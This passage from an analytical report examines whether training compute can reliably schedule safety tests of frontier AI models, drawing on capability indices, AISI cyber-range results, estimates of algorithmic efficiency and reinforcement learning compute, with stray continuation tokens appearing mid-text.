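| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.8x | 1.9x |

A 4x increase in compute roughly doubles the time horizon, so a developer whose last model managed one-hour tasks half the time might expect the next to manage two-hour tasks at the same rate. This forecast is useful, but it doesn't show which two-hour tasks the model will manage. METR (2026) acknowledges that the horizon itself depends on which tasks it includes, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

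Whitfill and colleagues also asked what happens if compute grows more slowly. They assumed that algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. The trend suggests that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2029, but under OpenAI's own spending projections it would do so in 2033. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays are longer, and the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. They assume that AI systems do not speed up research without more compute, and they do not regard two model families as decisive evidence.

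### A network attack in 32 steps

Public measurements exist for one dangerous ability, carrying out cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

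A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do better by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer one also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". The networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results overstate how well the models would do against a well-run company.

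When a task has many steps, steady progress on each step produces uneven gains on the whole task. This simplified example uses a model that has the same chance of failing at each of the 32 steps and stops at the first failure. In the rows below, the failure rate per step halves each time.

| Chance of failing at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
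| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

Someone counting finished attacks over ten attempts would not notice the first halving, but would usually see one or two after the second and four or five after the third. Equal improvements in the underlying skill give unequal steps in the result, even though nothing discontinuous has happened. AISI's count of completed steps is much better for escalation, because it would have shown Opus 4.6 halfway along when its count of finished attacks was still zero. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly scores this network by nine milestones. Finished attacks still matter to someone defending a real network.

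The real models did a little worse than the simple assumption predicts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and should have finished about 22% of the time, but it finished none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and should have finished nearly half of the time. Some late steps are probably harder than the rest, which would make the jump even sharper when a model learns to get past them.

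Outsiders can't plot these points against training compute, because Anthropic has not published the compute of Opus 4.6 or of either Mythos Preview checkpoint. Publishing those figures alongside the scores would show competitors how efficient its methods are. The increase from 16 steps to 22 could correspond to 2x more compute or 10x more. The two checkpoints presumably share most of their pretraining, so their compute may differ by far less than 4x, however it is counted.

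Forecasting by date did not work well here either. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Part of the difficulty is that the test had no tasks long enough to find Mythos Preview's limit. It solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a cap on its run-time computation. Developers also don't necessarily aim for such gains. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvement in autonomy and programming.

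### A steady average

Progress looks far more orderly when many benchmarks are combined. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one score per model while allowing for how hard each benchmark is. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch refits it as new results come in, so old scores can shift by a few points, as Globaia explains. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. In a more recent one, with data to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored within a point of the trend line.

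This progress is steady over time, though, not relative to compute. In the same analysis, non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. If effective compute from pretraining grew at the same pace throughout, a 4x increase brought more than twice as many points after the change as before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the break to several changes within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more run-time compute. A conversion rate between compute and index points estimated in early 2024 would have been badly wrong a year later.

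The average also doesn't show which abilities improved. The same report found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The fourth gives models only five tries at writing working code, with no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

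Progress in cybersecurity also differed from progress on the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead on cyber, but its general index score at release in April, 158.7, was slightly below trend, so the general index alone would not have shown its lead in cyber.

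### How large a step the evidence allows

The general index can be used to estimate roughly how much capability an escalation step adds. The estimates below assume that raw compute and algorithmic efficiency have kept growing at the rates Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, which together give about 11.8x a year. They cover the three companies' early testing intervals, using a gain of 14 index points a year and the highest and lowest exponents for the time horizon.

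| Increase in effective compute | Expected gain on the index | Expected growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 4 points | 1.4x to 1.6x |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 8 points | 1.9x to 2.6x |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 10 points | 2.3x to 3.5x |

Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next leading model runs from about 3 points below the trend to 5 points above it. A developer that plans a 4x increase and expects 8 points should be ready for 5 to 13. At the same conversion rate, a 10x increase would normally bring 13 points, so a 4x step could exceed the 6x buffer that Anthropic planned and later dropped. A 2x increase could bring as much as 9 points, equivalent to about 5x, which is within that buffer. If a developer wants a buffer of that size to hold, the evidence on general capability supports steps of about 2x but not 4x.

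The evidence for a predictable step is weaker for a single dangerous skill. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend on cyber, which amounts to about 4x in effective compute at the same pace. The upper end of 13 months amounts to about 14x. A 2x step plus a 4x surprise makes 8x, which exceeds the buffer. Smaller steps would help only up to a point, since two checkpoints of one model can differ noticeably. A developer would do better to base the step size on test results, with a maximum of 2x while models still fail early in the attack chain. Once a model gets halfway through an attack, the steps should be much smaller, with a full test of every new checkpoint. This rule is a judgement based on a few public results. Anthropic and its competitors could check it against their own logs, which show the compute behind each checkpoint.

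## Whether algorithmic efficiency can be measured well enough to correct the count

The estimate that a 4x step brings about 8 index points assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8x a year, the rate Anthropic gave for 2018 to 2024. Other published estimates run from about 1x to 60x. A developer that tests after every 4x increase in effective compute would test about once a year at the bottom of that range and four times a year at the top. Which estimate it should use depends on how researchers obtained each one, and some don't measure what a developer at the frontier needs to know.

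### A line through the cheapest models

The most direct method starts from a fixed level of performance, such as a score of 35 on a benchmark index. The researcher lists every model that reached this level, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only those that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. On a logarithmic scale, the compute of these record-setters falls over time, and the slope of a straight line through them gives the yearly gain in efficiency. Researchers often quote the gain as a halving time of h months, which converts to a yearly factor of

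$$g = 2^{12/h}$$

A halving time of 8 months is therefore about 2.8x a year.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months (2.9x a year), while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000x a year). Short gaps between model releases can also distort the estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a careless analyst could extrapolate from this pair to a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, a year.

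A second method fits one statistical model to all the data at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the result as a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or about 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The widely used figure of 3x a year comes from this estimate. The estimate covers pretraining only, and according to Epoch AI its interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x after a data update.

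The 2024 estimate also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

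These methods all treat efficiency as a residual, the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the way economists estimate productivity. Any error in the compute estimate therefore carries over into the efficiency figure. If outsiders estimate a model's compute at half the true value, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Outsiders often have no estimate at all. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of public data, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in its sample.

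### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Benchmarks wear out within a year or two, because the best models soon get nearly everything right, so a researcher can't follow one test for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on how far its capability C lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty D:

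$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α differs between benchmarks. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. The models had taken overlapping sets of tests, so a computer could find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all 1,324 scores and compare models that had never taken the same test. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

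Ho and colleagues then brought in training compute F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by

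$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in k become large errors in the result. For the Llama 2 models, k was 0.20, which implies a yearly gain of 4x. For the Llama 3.1 models, it was 0.12, which implies 20x, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Across the three model families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year, based on twelve models in total.

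Other reasonable choices with the same data also change the answer. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7x, though this method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20x. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gives 9x. Ho and colleagues also drew lines through the models that used the least compute, and got estimates from 2x to 400x depending on the capability level, with a median of about 10x.

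### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest headline figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who wrote it and also worked on the proposal to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, applied the line method to models from 2023 to 2025. He used Epoch's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For example, 30 of his models scored at least 35 on the index, and five of them set a new low for compute between January and September 2025. The line through those five falls about 8x in under eight months, a rate of 26x a year.

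The median over all the levels he tried was 16x. A mean weighted toward the levels he trusted was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Results at single levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. He forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

The line method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so a compute estimate that is far too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. Scher found that wrong estimates for a couple of models had produced rates such as 200x in early versions of his analysis, and he corrected them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher removed them and got 44x and 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection, though he still considered the method unreliable. They disagreed much more about the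 strength of the method's evidence than about how far the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall in a year, for which Scher's central forecast was 20x and Shah's was about 13x.

This rate measures how quickly others can repeat what one developer has already done. A developer scaling up at the frontier instead needs to know its gain in effective compute over its own last model. Scher drew this distinction and wrote that his analysis covered only catching up. Nobody can observe the frontier rate directly, because nobody trains the huge model with the old method.

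Catching up is easier than leading because the follower can train on text that a stronger model wrote, knows the result is achievable, and may have read how the leader did it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives an idea of the difference. Over its sample period, improvements that all developers shared made training 7.5x more efficient, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000x. The larger figure also includes gains specific to one developer or one model.

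Regulators do need the catch-up rate, because it determines how long a fixed compute threshold marks the same level of ability. The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 25 months at 3x a year, 10 months at 16x and 7 months at 57x. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3x to 60x to argue that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that dangerous models could eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

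| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6x | 1x to 50x | Method quality of the most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9x | 3x to 40x | Method quality of the most efficient models |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2x to 30,000x, by level | Compute to repeat a score already reached |
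| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | A best guess for all training, including post-training |

### How many tests fit in a year

The spread matters a great deal to a developer that schedules its tests by effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. The following table combines this with four values for efficiency growth, taken from the low end, middle and high end of the estimates. The number of fourfold steps per year is the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute divided by the logarithm of 4.

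| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Steps of 4x per year | Months between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 1.2 | 10 |
| 3x | 15x | 2.0 | 6 |
| 6x | 30x | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50x | 250x | 4.0 | 3 |

The first three rows are fairly close together because the logarithm compresses differences. Doubling the efficiency estimate from 3x to 6x adds only half a test a year. But an error in the estimate also changes how much effective compute grows between tests. Suppose a developer estimates a 3x gain and therefore tests every six months. If the true gain is 6x, effective compute grows by the square root of 30, or 5.5x, between tests, which is just within the 6x buffer that Anthropic once used. If the true gain is 50x, it grows by 16x. If there is no gain, it grows by only 2.2x, and the developer has tested more often than necessary.

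Some writers avoid the problem by choosing a cautious total. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, spending and algorithms and uses a conservative estimate of 10x a year for effective compute. That is 1.7 steps of 4x a year, fewer than in three of the four rows of the table. A low estimate is conservative for forecasting rapid progress, but a high one is the conservative choice for deciding when to run safety tests, because underestimating growth could delay them.

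### Gains that appear only at scale

The methods described so far treat efficiency as one multiplier for small and large training runs alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach one level of loss and 29x less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the LSTM and transformer trends to the scale of 2023 models gives a gain of about 350x.

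The gain grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.06 with an old method and −0.09 with a new one. To match the new method, the old one then needs an amount of compute that grows as

$$C_{\text{old}} \propto C_{\text{new}}^{0.09/0.06} = C_{\text{new}}^{1.5}$$

Suppose a developer trains two models with the new method and gives the second one 4x more compute. Effective compute grows 4x when measured against the new method, but 8x when measured against the old one, since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. The choice of reference changes the measured growth by a factor of two, even though the developer used the same method for both runs.

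Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case in which measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. When a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers is measured against LSTMs, efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, but against ordinary transformers the gain stays at about 2x. Anthropic's old definition partly avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the last one the company had tested comprehensively, so the reference was never more than a few steps old. The problem remains for a scale that measures a decade of progress against one old baseline.

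In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year, compared with about 22,000x in the 2024 estimate. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of that gain to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and amount of text, which Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded from fits to published models that changes in the slope were negligible.

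*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this result conclusive, which seems too strong. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, their finding suggests that a frontier developer that keeps the same basic design should apply a smaller correction than the yearly figures imply. Part of the gain attributed to new algorithms in those figures would come from old algorithms giving larger gains at larger scale, and a comparison with the developer's last model already counts that part as raw compute.

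### What else gets into the factor

These estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, and data can help one skill far more than another. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the measured gain comes from data. Patel and Han reached a similar conclusion in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* after retraining small models with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. If they are right, a single efficiency figure is an average over skills that improve at different rates, much as one radiotherapy schedule gives different effective doses to different tissues. The Rosetta Stone data shows signs of this. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's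 Gemini models did the reverse.

A distilled model looks efficient when the count leaves out the compute someone else used to train the original model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's own training run gives a gain of about 33x. If the count includes the original model, as the European guidelines require, the total is 103% of the original and there is no gain. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scher thinks it is wrong to exclude them, since developers who are catching up will use existing models anyway. He is right about those developers, but distillation matters much less for a developer trying to surpass its own best model, because it has no stronger model to copy.

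Benchmark scores can be inflated because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to well-known tests. Newer models may therefore score higher without being more capable. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks whose results the major developers publish with benchmarks those developers ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks developers publish, a difference that chance could explain. But with Ho and colleagues' value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so an error too small to detect on the capability scale can be as large as a full 2x escalation step.

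The index that Scher used has a further bias because it tests each reasoning model at its highest effort. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from extra compute at run time.

### What a developer can measure for itself

Most of these problems affect outsiders more than the developer. A company knows its own training compute and which models it distilled, and it can write test questions and keep them private. It can also compare its old and new methods on small models, which outsiders can't do. This comparison gives it a value of k for its own models, so it doesn't need to use one estimated from three Llama families.

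Small experiments can understate or overstate an efficiency gain. A company that measures each improvement separately and multiplies the results will probably overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues predicted a combined gain of 21.7x this way and measured 7.9x. A company will also overstate the gain from a new method if its engineers spent months tuning it and no time tuning the old one. Both mistakes make the planned step look larger than it is, so the company tests sooner than it had to.

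Underestimating a method's gain at full scale is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the old method's scaling exponent is 0.09 and the new one's is 0.10, a difference that is easy to miss in small runs. A gain of 1.5x at a thousandth of the final compute then becomes 3.2x at full scale. A developer that planned a 4x step, by raising raw compute 2.7x with a method it believed to be 1.5x better, would get a step of about 8.6x. Historically, the improvements that mattered most were ones whose gains grew with scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI and written by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gains can also shrink with scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

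The developer could avoid most of the extrapolation by using the new method to train one model with the same compute as its last tested model. If the next model uses 4x that compute, the extra run costs a quarter as much as the next one. It would show how much better the new method is at nearly the right scale, and with the exponents above, the gain would grow only another 17% between that run and the larger one. The developer could also test the intermediate model for dangerous abilities, which would separate the effect of the new method from that of the extra compute. This would take a few months and produce a model that the company may not be able to sell, which is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

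A company that isn't willing to do this can still plan around the top of its uncertainty range. Suppose small runs suggest a new method is between 1.5x and 2.5x better. To keep the whole step under 4x, the company should raise raw compute by no more than 1.6x, even though the lower figure would allow 2.7x.

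## Whether reinforcement learning and synthetic data fit the same scale

A developer can compare two pretraining methods because both are meant to lower the loss on the same kind of text. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, and developers have put a growing share of their training compute into it since late 2024. The total operation count now includes both, so a developer that plans its scaling steps by that total has to know whether an operation in one phase has as much effect as an operation in the other.

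### What an operation buys

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training software uses those marks to adjust the weights before the next batch.

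Under the 6ND rule's accounting, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, the compute per token trained on rises to 14N. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks, each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, and the developer trains on every attempt. This takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.4% of the model's pretraining compute.

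Pretraining corrects the model at every token and uses about 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per correction. In this example, reinforcement learning gives one pass-or-fail result per attempt and uses 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP for each, about 13,000 times as much. Each result carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the outcome is nearly certain. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, a result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

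The few bits of information in a reinforcement learning verdict can still be very useful. Pretraining teaches a model what people tend to write, while a verdict shows whether the model's own approach worked, which it may not be able to learn from any amount of general text. OpenAI's o3 reasoning model was far better at hard problems than GPT-4o, although reinforcement learning can have supplied only a tiny fraction of the information in o3's weights.

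Chip time is also a poor guide to the number of operations in reinforcement learning, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. By one informal estimate, pretraining performs about four times as many FLOP as reinforcement learning in the same chip time. An outsider who multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time would therefore overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning more than that used for pretraining.

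### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation had taken roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

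According to Epoch AI, developers until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With these techniques, a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the total cost about ninefold.

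OpenAI could in principle have used the same techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs good practice tasks, which take time to design, and many experiments, which cost more on a larger model because the model has to work through all the tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

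Much of this is inference, because OpenAI published neither count and Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the benchmark. The $200 million is only illustrative, since a footnote puts the cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

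The episode doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, starts from the scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months and that probably differed little in method. It uses the trend in those scores to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. OpenAI had found a second use of compute that improved models more per operation, so it put much more compute into that and less into pretraining.

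A developer that tested its models at every 2x increase in raw compute would have had no reason to test GPT-5. Anthropic's 2024 definition of effective compute might not have helped, because it covered only the pretrained model, and GPT-5's pretrained model was probably not much better than GPT-4.5's. A rule requiring tests every six months would not have required one yet either. OpenAI would test a new flagship before release anyway, but for reasons unrelated to compute.

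### A hundredfold rise that hardly shows

Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could scale it up many times over without changing the total much. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold in each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in total over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
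| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |

From the first row to the third, reinforcement learning compute grows 100x, but total compute grows only 1.98x, just short of a 2x trigger. Toby Ord, who proposed the exchange rate for run-time compute, thinks OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 may have been one of these tenfold increases in reinforcement learning that add little to the total. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggests that the company had reached the third row by July 2025.

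At that point the total starts to grow quickly again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would cover the first three rows in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of text or practice tasks.

The prediction seems to have held. OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in its largest training run, using more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the chips were only as fast as an Nvidia H100, 100,000 of them could perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days at full speed. Outsiders can't place Astra in the table, because the chip count doesn't show how OpenAI divided the work between pretraining and reinforcement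 learning.

### An uncertain rate of exchange

One could still keep a single scale by converting reinforcement learning into the amount of pretraining that would give the same gain. In October 2025, Ord tried to estimate the conversion rate, mostly from two charts OpenAI published.

The first chart, published with the announcement of o1, plots scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against the compute used at run time. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both seem to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and more run-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The reinforcement-learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000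 times the compute. In the second chart, from the launch of o3, about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate.

Ord then combined this with two estimates that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more run-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time compute, it would take a millionfold increase to match 100 times more pretraining. If ρ is the number of orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning that equal one of pretraining, then multiplying reinforcement learning by R gives a compute-equivalent gain of

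$$K = R^{1/\rho}$$

Ord's estimates imply that ρ is 3. A critic who replied to him guessed 1.5 to 2. Epoch AI said that tripling reinforcement learning compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which implies a ρ of 1 or less for the first reasoning models.

| ρ | Gain from 10x more reinforcement learning | Gain from 100x more | Increase needed to match 100x more pretraining |
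|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 100x | 100x |
| 1.5 | 4.6x | 22x | 1,000x |
| 2 | 3.2x | 10x | 10,000x |
| 3 | 2.2x | 4.6x | 1,000,000x |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would pass Anthropic's old 4x trigger at the first two rates but not at the other two. The rates probably differ partly because of how much improvement is credited to the training. Ord separates the gain at a fixed length of reasoning from the gain from reasoning longer. The first reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and he attributes most of their improvement to those extra tokens. Epoch AI appears to credit the training with all of it in its comparison.

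The millionfold figure rests on a few charts, mostly of mathematics scores from one company, and exponentiation turns a small error in ρ into a huge one. Ord explained the shallower slope by pointing out that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, but the critic noted that a constant difference in efficiency only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, without changing its slope. For the slope to be shallower, reinforcement learning has to become less efficient as it goes on.

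Longer attempts are one way this can happen. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps s, the compute used so far is

$$C \propto 1 + 2 + \dots + s \approx \frac{s^2}{2}$$

A hundred times more compute then gives only ten times more steps, which halves the slope. The critic also suspected that models were practising on too few tasks and learning their quirks, which developers can fix by writing more tasks. If so, ρ would fall whenever a developer improved its collection of tasks, and a rate measured on one model would be out of date for the next.

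Another reply is that there may be no exchange rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. A weak model that reasons for longer eventually stops improving, and reinforcement learning seems to raise the level at which this happens. Some skills, such as working for hours with software tools, may be almost impossible to learn from existing text. For those skills, pretraining and reinforcement learning act more like two drugs that work only in combination, so converting a dose of one into a dose of the other means little.

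Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its usual pace through September 2026, but this doesn't settle whether Ord was right, because developers were also improving pretraining and run-time reasoning.

### Training on a predecessor's reasoning

Run-time compute can also feed back into training, as Ord described in his earlier essay on the subject. A developer lets a model reason at great length on many questions, keeps the answers that pass a check, trains a successor to produce equally good answers with less reasoning, and then repeats the process with the successor. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned in much the same way. A slow search found better moves than the network alone would choose, the network learned to imitate them, and the search started again from the improved network.

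At the rate Ord used to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, 100 times more run-time compute is worth about 22 times more pretraining. A single round would therefore multiply effective compute by at most about 22, if the successor model absorbed the full benefit. It probably absorbs only part, and the method works best where someone can check the answers.

The compute needed to generate synthetic data depends heavily on how much of the output the developer keeps. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text, it uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of its own pretraining compute. If the developer keeps only one token in a hundred, a trillion usable tokens take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the pretraining compute. Most published estimates leave out the compute used to generate data, though the European rules include it.

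Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train a larger model should count toward a smaller model's total when the larger one writes the smaller one's training data. Suppose a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, its student took 10^25, and the teacher used 10^24 to write the student's data. The student's count is 10^25 FLOP for its own run, 1.1 × 10^25 with the data generation included, and 1.11 × 10^26 with the teacher's training included as well. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write some of GPT-5's training data, which nobody outside the company has established, GPT-5's full count would include all of GPT-4.5's and so exceed it.

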